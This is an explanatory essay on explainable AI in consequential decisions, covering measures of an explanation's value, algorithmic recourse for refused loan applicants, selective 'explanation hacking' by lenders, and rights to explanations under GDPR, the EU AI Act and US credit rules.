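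The version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning separates three quantities.

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Theoretical value | An ideal decision-maker's score with the available information, minus the baseline |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal decision-maker's score with people's own judgements and the available information, minus the score with people's judgements alone |
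| Behavioural value | People's average score with the explanation, minus their average score without it |

The theoretical value of a standard explanation comes entirely from the input and measures how much the explanation could help people extract from it. The human-complementary value counts only what people's judgements don't already reflect. In an example about house prices, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal decision-maker's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the ideal decision-maker already had a person's estimate of the price, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points. People's estimates evidently already reflected much of this information.

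Only an experiment can measure the behavioural value. In the earlier example of patients for whom *e* is 0.5, a doctor might order no biopsies if she doesn't see the explanation, which scores 0.5. If the explanation leads her to order one for four-fifths of the high-risk patients and nobody else, she scores 0.58, so its behavioural value is 0.08 out of a possible 0.1. If it alarms her into ordering a biopsy for everyone, her score drops to 0.3 and the behavioural value is −0.2. The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value when people score below the baseline without the explanation. A doctor who ordered a biopsy for everyone without the explanation, and acted perfectly with it, would gain 0.3.

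Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the theoretical and human-complementary values before recruiting participants. If either is small, the task is a poor test of the explanation. Without these checks, the field's many null results and the meta-analysis of human-AI decisions that the paper cites are hard to interpret, because the explanation may have failed or the task may have left no room for improvement.

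Plenty of room for improvement does not guarantee an improvement, though. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), a companion paper, reports a task in which the AI predictions carried about 65 per cent of the possible information value and people's own decisions about 15 per cent. When people could see the predictions, their decisions reached only 30 per cent, so they left much of the available information unused.

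### Decisions without a known utility or a right answer

All these calculations need a utility for every result. A researcher can assign one in an experiment, but patients differ in how much they dread a biopsy, and nobody has measured how much Evan values his evenings with his father. In the paper's example of a rejected loan applicant, the utility of a changed application depends only on how close the model's prediction comes to the desired one. Taking a second job and asking for a smaller loan would count as equally good if both led to approval, however much effort each took. A fuller utility function could include effort and whatever else matters to the applicant, but someone would have to find out what that is.

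Researchers who assume the wrong utilities can make sensible people look irrational. Hullman notes that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Suppose a researcher assumes that *e* is 0.5, but for one participant it is 0.95. If that participant declines a biopsy at 90 per cent risk, the researcher will record under-reliance, although the decision was right given what the participant cares about.

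Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, argues that researchers don't need to know the exact utilities, because they can study a whole class of utility functions or compare a few plausible ones. The paper makes this precise for choices that depend on whether something is true or false. Any such problem can be broken down into simpler ones, each with a single threshold at which the best action changes. In the biopsy example that threshold is *e*, so studying the class means calculating every row of the table instead of picking one. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good whatever the patient's values are.

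The method is less helpful for measuring how much a signal is worth. Hullman and colleagues suggest taking the lowest value across all thresholds. In the biopsy example this is zero, because the signal is worth nothing to patients with very low or very high thresholds. It will also be zero for any other signal that always leaves some doubt. A researcher can get a more useful answer only by narrowing the range of thresholds. If every patient's *e* lies between 0.2 and 0.7, the signal is worth at least 0.05 to each of them. But to justify that range, the researcher has to know something about what the patients value.

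A missing ground truth is harder to deal with, because these calculations need one, as the measures of reliance do. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) requires one for any study that evaluates how well people decide. Hullman accepts that decision theory does not apply where no ground truth can be defined, but says researchers should not evaluate decisions in such cases. This is a fair warning to anyone who reports that an explanation "improved" people's decisions without defining an improvement, but it seems too strong as a general rule. If Evan moves back in with his parents because he has misread the interest rate on the loan, a friend can point out the mistake without knowing whether the move is right for him.

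An explanation can change what a person thinks is at stake. A reader of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would be more likely to regret it. The explanation is that the department mistreats women. Some students might enrol out of indignation after learning this, and on average they would regret it more. The explanation does harm if regret is the only measure, but these students may care more about standing up to the department, and they would not have known about the mistreatment without the explanation. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the wrong decision problem.

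A person may also have no settled utilities to discover. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) discusses hard choices, in which the best options are on a par, and transformative choices, in which people cannot know beforehand what the options would be worth to them. Having a first child is a standard example of a transformative choice. Villiger argues that even an AI system that draws correct conclusions from the existing data cannot make such a choice rational, because the necessary information about value does not exist. In a hard choice, the system can still help by supporting a person who is committing to one of the options and creating new reasons for it. A value-of-information calculation would not count this help, because there is no correct option for the person to get closer to.

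Hullman and colleagues concede that some decisions are too individual, or too dependent on an unusual future, for past data to be a good guide. They leave the question of what explanations could do in those cases to later work. Felin, in *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, argues that people should not delegate such decisions to AI. Taking a job abroad could well be one of them, but someone might still ask a chatbot about it and would want to know what its answer assumed.

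### Explanations suited to the listener's decision

Philosophers have reached a similar view by studying how people explain things to each other. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from a listener who asks why something happened and has decisions to make. The speaker answers by citing a cause. Harding and colleagues measure how good the explanation is by how much it helps the listener:

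goodness = listener's expected reward after the explanation − listener's expected reward without it

In the main example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby and is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. He knows about the burned house's roof and the drought, but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely.

| | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone causes fires | Both are needed | Either is enough |
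|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the fire needed both thatch and drought. Bob's friend Alice can truthfully say that the house burned because of the thatch, which rules out the second column, or because of the drought, which rules out the first. Both answers are equally informative, since each eliminates one of four equally likely possibilities. But the answer about thatch is more useful to Bob, because his decision depends on whether thatch contributes to fires.

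The benefit here depends on Bob being an imperfect decision-maker. Given the numbers in the table, keeping the roof has an expected reward of −0.5 before Alice says anything, so an ideal Bob would replace it anyway and neither answer would help him. Harding and colleagues model listeners who choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. If Bob takes Alice's words literally and the model's setting for how reliably he chooses is 1, his chance of replacing the roof rises from 62 to 73 per cent when she mentions the thatch. It falls to 58 per cent when she mentions the drought, so he is worse off than if she had said nothing, even though her statement is true. An explanation could change an ideal Bob's decision too if keeping the roof were worth 4 instead of 1 when drought alone causes fires. He would then keep it until he heard about the thatch.

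Bob also knows the facts about the house, but he still learns something from the explanation because he is unsure how those facts relate to the outcome. The ideal decision-maker in Proposition 1 already knows this, so Bob's case doesn't contradict the proposition. Explanations are useful in the communication-first account because its model assumes that the decision-maker lacks this knowledge.

A good explanation can also serve people who want opposite things. Harding and colleagues imagine another Bob, who wants his house to burn down so he can claim the insurance. He also benefits from hearing about the thatch, because it tells him to keep his roof. A recommendation to replace it would help only the first Bob. If Bob is instead deciding whether to move away from the drought, Alice should mention the drought. If she does not know his plans, she can weight the decisions he might face by how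 likely they are, or try to tell him which factor he could change to alter the outcome. But she still needs some idea of how he would rank the outcomes, so the account does not remove the problem of unknown utilities.

Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In another of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he recently forgot. When Bob asks why Charlie is cross, Alice says it is because Bob was late. Bob already knew that his lateness was part of the reason, but he can infer that the forgotten birthday is not, since otherwise Alice would have mentioned it. Similarly, if Evan's refusal letter mentions only his income, he will probably assume that his credit rating is not an obstacle.

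That inference is reasonable if the speaker knows the causes and wants to help, as Harding and colleagues assume in their examples. But a lender may want to discourage complaints instead, and a language model's explanation of its own answer may not identify the actual causes. What the letter left out could then mislead Evan, even if every sentence in it was true.

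## Explanations that tell a refused applicant what to change

A higher income was only one of the changes that might have got Evan his loan. Algorithmic recourse methods search for the easiest feasible change that would reverse the decision, and they treat the lender's model as fixed.

### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

Wachter and colleagues (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations partly so that people could see what to change to get a better result. Their method searches for an input close to the applicant's own that reaches a target score. The method of Ustun and colleagues (2019) looks only at features the person can change, and the changes have to flip the decision. They define recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model, a definition that *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) quotes.

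Researchers usually write the problem like this:

minimise cost(*a*, *x*) over all actions *a*

subject to: *h*(*x* after *a*) = approve, and *a* is feasible

Here *x* is the applicant's current profile, *h* is the lender's model, and the cost is supposed to represent the applicant's effort. Most methods instead use a distance, such as proximity, which adds up the sizes of the changes, or sparsity, which counts how many features change. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked these cost functions, either computationally or with people.

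An invented lender shows how the search works. It measures money in units of $10,000 and approves anyone who scores 2 or more:

score = 0.4 × income + 0.3 × savings − 0.5 × missed payments

Nora earns $40,000, has $10,000 in savings and has missed one payment. Her score is 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4, so she needs another 0.6. All four changes in the table would bring her to exactly 2.

| Change | Total size | Features changed |
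|---|---|---|
| Earn $15,000 more | 1.5 | 1 |
| Save $20,000 more | 2 | 1 |
| Earn $7,500 more and save $10,000 more | 1.75 | 2 |
| Have no missed payment and earn $2,500 more | 1.25 | 2 |

A search that minimised total size and ignored feasibility would choose the last row, which is useless to Nora because she can't go back and make the payment. Once the lender rules that out, the option with the smallest total is to earn $15,000 more. But this ranking is right only if a dollar of extra pay takes as much effort as a dollar of extra savings. If Nora found the extra pay twice as hard to get, the total for earning $15,000 more would be 3, compared with 2 for saving $20,000.

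### When one change brings about another

The table assumes that Nora can change her income without affecting her savings. Suppose instead that each extra dollar of income adds 50 cents to her savings. If *d* is the increase in her income, in units of $10,000, she needs:

0.4*d* + 0.3 × 0.5*d* = 0.6, so *d* = 0.6 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.09

She has to earn only about $10,900 more, because the extra income will also increase her savings by about $5,450. A lender that ignored this link between income and savings would tell her to earn over $4,000 a year more than necessary. But she has to wait for the savings to build up, because she would score only 1.84 if she reapplied on the day of her pay rise.

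Ignoring such links can also lead to advice that understates the change needed. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need another 0.5 of income. But if people spend a share α of any extra income, the applicant needs 0.5 ÷ (1 − α). An applicant who spends half of any raise therefore needs a full extra unit, twice the simple estimate, and one who spends all of it can't qualify by earning more.

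Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have got the loan from the actions that would have led to that profile. A lender can find the profile using only its own model, but to recommend actions it also has to know how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, which it cannot fully learn from data on past applicants. The researchers' survey covers more than 50 papers, and the vast majority of the methods produce profiles. A lender that presents such a profile as advice assumes that applicants can change each figure independently.

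Even a correct causal link may hold only on average. If Nora saved 20 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, she would need to earn about $13,000 more, so the advice to earn $10,900 more would leave her short.

### What one applicant can change and another cannot

Ruth has the same income, savings and missed payment as Nora, but she looks after a disabled relative full time and lives on a fixed pension. She can't earn more, so her smallest single change would be to save another $20,000, half her yearly income. She could also wait for the missed payment to drop off her record. If it did, her score would rise to 1.9, and about $3,300 in extra savings would take her to 2. The distance measures don't show how long she would have to wait. If she can't save at all, the optimisation problem has no solution, because she would still be refused at 1.9.

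Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, build such differences into the problem. A hard constraint says that a person cannot act on a feature, such as Ruth's income. A soft constraint says how difficult a change would be, or how far the person could take it. The problem then becomes:

minimise the sum of *w*ᵢ × (cost of changing feature *i*)

subject to: the model approves, the action is feasible for this person, and the resulting profile is plausible

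The weight *w*ᵢ is higher for features the person finds harder to change. A profile is plausible if it resembles those of real applicants. Budde and colleagues propose finding the constraints by asking people before generating any advice. Applicants could sort features into those they can and cannot change, rank them by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score.

The researchers then tested the effect of limiting what people can change. They used partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features (income, savings, loan duration and loan amount) and randomly chose which of them each simulated applicant could change. An exact search was restricted to plausible profiles, while a faster method using neural networks favoured them but did not require them.

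| Features each person could change | Exact search reversed the refusal | Fast method reversed the refusal | Fast method's profile was plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only one feature, the exact search found a change that would get about one in five approved. The fast method seems to find one for many more people, but mostly by recommending profiles that few real applicants have. The average effort needed to follow the advice rose only slightly as the constraints tightened, so a lender that tracked only that average could easily miss how many people had no workable option.

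Soft constraints, which rank features instead of excluding them, caused fewer problems, and the exact search still reversed 95.9 per cent of refusals. But for between 39 and 49 per cent of people, it recommended changing the feature they least wanted to change, down from 61 per cent when it ignored their preferences. If Evan marks income as "very hard to change", a system may still recommend a second job. If he marks it as impossible, the system will search for other changes and may find none. He has to choose between these two answers, and neither quite describes evening work, which he could take but would not accept.

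Budde and colleagues also used the loan data to show how constraints can affect fairness. They let each person change only two features. Some people were more likely to be able to change income and savings, and others the loan's amount and duration. In one scenario, they assigned the first pattern to 90 per cent of white applicants and 5 per cent of non-white applicants. Race had no effect on anything else in the data, but gaps appeared in how much effort the advice required and how plausible it was, and non-white women fared worst. Without personal constraints, the advice already required more effort from women than from men, and even randomly assigned constraints widened this gap. The researchers invented these patterns, so the case study doesn't measure how large such gaps are in real lending. It does show that an audit could find a system fair only because the audit assumed that everyone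 could make the same changes.

A lender that doesn't know an applicant's constraints can offer several options. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions*, choose a set of options by imagining many possible applicants with different preferences. They estimate how hard the easiest option in the set would be for each imagined applicant, and choose the set with the lowest average difficulty.

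Suppose Nora's lender thinks that one of two changes, earning more or saving more, is three times as hard for her as the other, but doesn't know which. If it suggests only earning $15,000 more, the difficulty is 1.5 in one case and 4.5 in the other, for an average of 3. Suggesting a mixture of $7,500 in income and $10,000 in savings is worse, with an average of 3.5. If the lender offers an income-only option and a savings-only option and lets Nora choose, the average drops to 1.75.

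In simulations on US census data, the best version of this method gave 76 per cent of simulated people an option below a set limit of difficulty, compared with 50 per cent for the best competing method. A popular method that looks for a varied set of profiles similar to the person's own achieved this for only 2 per cent. Variety alone therefore did little good if the options were not easy for the individual to carry out.

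### Approval without a better chance of repaying

Nora could also reach a score of 2 by borrowing $20,000 from her brother and keeping it in her account until the lender had checked her savings. The model's prediction would change, but she would be no more likely to repay the loan. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. Most recourse methods look for steps that change the prediction, so they can recommend steps like these as readily as ones that make someone a better borrower.

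This also affects applicants who follow the advice honestly. If enough people borrow money to inflate their savings, savings will predict repayment less accurately. Retraining the lender's model on these borrowers may then reduce the weight on savings from 0.3 to, say, 0.2. An applicant with Nora's income who had spent years saving an extra $20,000 would then score 1.7 and be refused again.

Avasarala and colleagues model this cycle mathematically. The lender sets the weights, applicants respond to them, and the lender retrains the model on the results. An applicant's action can affect the features, the true outcome or both. People put more effort into a feature when it carries more weight and is easier to change. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if applicants do not respond too strongly. Their experiments on credit data suggest that a lender that takes causes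 into account can reduce the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. But their method assumes a linear model and a known causal map, which a lender may not have.

### When the applicant or the competition changes

Recourse advice is about a future decision, and the applicant's situation may have changed by then. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam without attending office hours. The university tells her to attend them and resit the exam two weeks later. Her ability will be much the same, but her sleep and stress may differ. Earlier causal methods treated the second attempt as a replay of the first with one thing changed, so they could make the outcome seem more certain than it was.

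Another of their examples, applied to the exam, shows why ordinary data may not be enough to predict the second result. Suppose scores average 0 among students who skip office hours and 1 among those who attend, with the same spread in both groups, and the pass mark is 1. A student who scored 0.5 without office hours might score 1.5 with them and pass, if she stays as far above average as before. But the data would look identical if office hours reversed the ranking, so that strong students benefited least. In that case she would score 0.5 again and fail.

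To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need recourse data, Plečko and colleagues' term for records of the same people before and after they follow the advice. Without these records, their method has to assume how closely a person's two results are related. A lender could start by comparing the first and second applications of people who reapplied.

Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies decisions in which only a fixed share of applicants can succeed. Suppose Nora's lender can fund only 20 loans and 20 people score above 2. If 30 refused applicants follow the advice and raise their scores to exactly 2, and the lender ranks everyone again, the original 20 still come first and none of the 30 gets a loan. They would have to raise their scores further, which would mean competing with one another and pushing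 out some of the original 20.

Jabbari's method therefore selects which applicants to advise and sets their target scores, accounting for how the cut-off will move. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, its advice succeeded significantly more often than advice based on the old cut-off. Personal targets could achieve the highest success rates but required more effort from applicants. A shared target was often the better compromise when the lender accepted a lower success rate.

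The method assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it. It may also work by withholding advice from some refused applicants, which is hard to justify to them. The problem does not arise if a lender approves everyone above a fixed score. An honest explanation should therefore tell applicants whether $10,900 more in income would be enough for approval or would only improve their ranking.

### Whether people would follow the advice

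Researchers know much more about whether a change would alter a prediction than about whether anyone would make it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rarely check the usual measures against human judgement. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant with only a high school diploma, for whom advice to get a master's degree may still do well on proximity.

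Yadav and colleagues asked annotators to compare advice from their method with advice from the strongest rival. The annotators considered 60 per cent of the new method's recommendations reasonable, against 33 per cent of the rival's. They preferred the new method in 57 per cent of cases and the rival in 25 per cent, with no preference in the rest. But the advice was for 100 invented people whose preferences the researchers had written, so the result shows that the method matched stated preferences better, not that anyone would act on the advice.

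*GAM Coach* (2023) tested an interactive tool that let people search for plans themselves and took their preferences into account. They saw about 15 plans on average before finding satisfactory ones, and most chose plans that felt realistic and within their control. They changed the loan amount most often, in 26.3 per cent of the chosen plans, followed by credit score in 18.8 per cent. This supports the idea that Evan might have preferred a smaller loan to a second job, although the plans in the study were not based on the participants' own finances.

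*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether people are willing to make the changes an explanation suggests. The study recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying to borrow a third of their annual income. Participants gave real details about their jobs, education and homes, and two weeks later learned that an AI system had refused them. Each then received five plans for getting approved. One changed as few features as possible, one made the smallest total change, and three were random. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

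Participants' willingness to act fell as the recommended changes grew, then levelled off once the plans were demanding. One participant said of a small change in working hours, "I'd do it in a heartbeat". Another, faced with 11 changes including a doctorate, did not want to "change various things just to apply for a loan".

The size of the change was not significantly related to whether people considered the plan a reasonable explanation. Some rejected small changes because they couldn't see how so little could have made the difference. One person, told to get a university degree instead of a junior college one, asked, "That's it?" Another gave the highest reasonableness rating to a plan that involved rising from employee to company president, because "the career is too different". People can therefore find a plan convincing as an explanation even when it is practically impossible to carry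 out, and may be unconvinced by an easy one.

The sceptics had reason for doubt, though. The experiment refused everybody under a hidden rule that loans could not exceed a quarter of annual income. To create each plan, the researchers found someone who earned at least a third more than the participant and listed the differences between them other than income. A participant who followed a plan to telework a little more would still have been refused unless this raised their pay. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would respond to small changes that would have reversed the decision.

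Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe the main finding as a moderate correlation between distance-based cost and willingness to act, but in the original result willingness fell only over short distances. To test whether language models could stand in for human participants, they asked 14 models to rate 200 plans based on German credit data. All 14 tended to give lower ratings to plans with higher costs, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.76 (1 would mean that the ratings followed cost perfectly). The ratings matched the general direction of people's responses, but they are weak evidence about what applicants would do because the models have no time or money to give up.

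People's attitude to the refusal may also matter. In a later car loan experiment with 534 people, before showing any advice, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima asked participants whether they accepted the decision. Those who rejected it found the advice less reasonable and less feasible. Some changed their minds when the advice seemed to explain the lender's criteria or offered a realistic plan. The researchers did not control who started out hostile, so they can't be sure that hostility caused the lower ratings. Hostility is still a plausible cause, and better cost functions would not reduce it.

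None of these participants had been refused a real loan. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains that this is hard to arrange in an experiment, because it would take a realistic situation in which people felt that a machine had treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. A lender could learn more by recording the advice it gave refused applicants, which of them tried to follow it, and why the others did not.

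### Choosing among true explanations

All four rows of Nora's table are true, and the lender can choose which one to tell her. If it also sells savings accounts, it might prefer to say that she needs another $20,000 in savings. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that this freedom undermines the ethical case for recourse. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A complex model may allow thousands of counterfactual explanations for a single decision.
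2. Nobody can use them all, so whoever provides the explanation has to select a few.
3. The provider can keep searching until it finds one that suits its own interests, or give different explanations to different people.
4. The explanation may then be true and still hide the reason that mattered most.

They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The comparison works well because each step may look innocent. A lender can mislead Nora without lying or intending to, if its staff prefer explanations that cause fewer complaints.

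In one example, a 65-year-old's loan application fails mostly because of age. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant had been five to ten years younger, or had both $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more in yearly income. Recourse methods leave out age because nobody can change it, so the applicant hears only about debt and income. The advice might work, but the applicant never learns that the lender penalised them for being close to retirement, which could be grounds for a challenge.

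Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object that recourse can shift responsibility onto the wrong person. They imagine a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture away from the walls and installed several fountains. The tenants could have done these things, but this would be an absurd explanation of the fire. Likewise, telling applicants how to improve themselves suggests that the lender's model is sound. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations should aim first to help people understand the decision, even if they can't act on the reasons.

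Sullivan and Kasirzadeh attribute to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) the view that recourse is valuable because people can pursue long-term goals only if they know which steps will work. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that understanding can also help people plan, because it is useful to know that an option is closed. But learning that income was the main reason for her refusal would not help Nora much if nobody told her how much more she needed.

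The best reply to the hacking argument is that the important question is who controls the selection of explanations. The two philosophers concede that the danger applies to all counterfactual explanations. An explanation that aims at understanding also requires somebody to select the most important reasons, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure which counterfactual is closest to the actual case. A lender that wanted to mislead people could exploit this too.

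A lender could publish its cost function and selection rule before it received any applications, much as scientists register an analysis before collecting data. Applicants could supply their own constraints and weights, as Budde and colleagues propose. The optimisation problem would then largely determine the explanation, and an outside auditor with access to the model could check it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry that tailoring explanations to people's interests creates more opportunities for abuse. Their objection is strong when the lender tailors explanations in private, but weaker when applicants choose the constraints and weights and can see how the lender used them.

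A published rule would not fix the retirement case, because even a lender that searches honestly for feasible changes will leave out age. The lender would have to give the most influential reason for the refusal as well as the easiest steps. The 65-year-old could then dispute the use of age, pay off some debt, or both. So the argument shows that recourse should not be the only explanation people get, but it is not a reason to withhold the steps from someone who also knows the main reason.

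The rule would also have to cover who receives advice. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) models a lender that benefits from offering recourse when the steps turn an applicant into a better customer. The lender offers recourse to applicants in a middle range and accepts or rejects the others outright. The argument from planning, by contrast, implies that everyone should have recourse. A lender that gives only honest explanations could therefore still have a commercial reason to refuse the weakest applicants without advice.

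## Explanations for challenging a decision

Every option in Nora's table involves accepting the lender's refusal as correct, but she could challenge it instead. Complying with a decision means changing one's own circumstances to meet the criteria, while contesting it means trying to show that it is wrong because the decision-maker relied on false information, or unjust because the criteria are unfair. Contestability is the extent to which people affected by a decision can contest it and get someone with authority to reconsider.

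### What Nora would need to know

Suppose the missed payment on Nora's record belongs to another customer with the same name. A letter advising her to earn $15,000 more would accurately reflect the lender's model but would not reveal the mistake. Recourse methods would probably omit the payment, just as they omitted the 65-year-old's age, although both are worth disputing.

| | To comply | To contest |
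|---|---|---|
| About Nora | Which of her circumstances she could change | Which data the lender used, and where they came from |
| About the lender | How large a change would be enough | Which rule it applied, and how much the missed payment counted |
| About the next step | When to apply again | Whom to ask for a review, by when, and with what evidence |

Correcting the record would not get Nora the loan by itself, but she would then need only $2,500 more in income, so she should dispute the payment before she looks for a better job.

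If the payment really was hers, but she missed it because she was in hospital, the data are right and her complaint is about the rule. She would need to know that the lender lowers the score by the same amount whatever the reason for a missed payment. She would also need to reach someone who can make an exception, since a clerk who can only correct records could not help her.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

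Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which is not binding, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to one.

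*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, settled that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

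CK appealed, and a Vienna court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

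The EU court, by contrast, held that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

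The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, and the explanation CK received seems not to have met it. The court was less demanding about content. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. Nora's lender might then mention only her income. But it would also have to make clear which data it used, and she has a separate right to see and check those data. Together, these safeguards would probably expose the false payment.

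The ruling is less useful for complying with a decision than for challenging it, because it doesn't require the changes to be attainable. A lender could tell the 65-year-old that it would have approved the loan for someone of 58, which would give the applicant strong grounds for a complaint but wouldn't help them qualify.

These rights also depend on how much a human contributes to the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Evan therefore keeps his rights if an officer signs whatever the score implies. If she considers his case properly, he can still see his data but has no claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes the same paradox in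 hospitals. A doctor usually makes the final decision there, and this oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may weaken their claim to an explanation.

### The AI Act's right, which has hardly begun

The EU's AI Act could fill this gap. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

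Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and with some exceptions. The list includes credit assessment, but AI in medical devices belongs mainly to a different high-risk category. Ankolekar describes the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations, but many patients will probably have no claim under Article 86.

The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 86* gives the article's date of application as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the Act's obligations. It did not change Article 86 but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For systems in Annex III, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, people therefore have a right to explanations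 of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 is formally in force, but it probably gives Evan nothing he could enforce before December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that it's enough that Annex III already lists credit assessment, but another amendment, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes this difficult. If a high-risk system is in service before the classification rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This condition applies to every credit model now in use, so if Evan's lender never significantly changes its model, he may not get an explanation even after December 2027. The rules are stricter for public authorities, which have to bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030.

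Once it takes effect, Article 86 may help people contest a decision more than it helps them meet the criteria. The "main elements" that must be explained should include the missed payment if it mattered, but need not include how much income would have been enough. The article also gives people no right to have the decision reconsidered.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant in writing. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must either include specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors behind the refusal.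 It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). The CFPB also pointed out that listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score does not count as giving the reasons for refusing them credit. It has since archived the circular, and it withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, so it still applies without the circulars.

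Nora's notice might list "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "delinquent past obligations". The second reason would alert her to the false payment record, while advice to earn $15,000 more would not. But she couldn't learn from either reason how much more she would have to earn. The notice must also name the federal agency that supervises the lender, where she can complain, but the lender doesn't have to offer her a review. If the error is in a credit report, she can dispute it under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

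| | Explanation owed | Would it help Nora comply? | Would it help her contest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | How the lender actually used her data | Only if the lender chooses to mention changes she can make | Yes, and she can usually demand human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not much | Partly, but with no right to a review in the article, and probably not before December 2027 |
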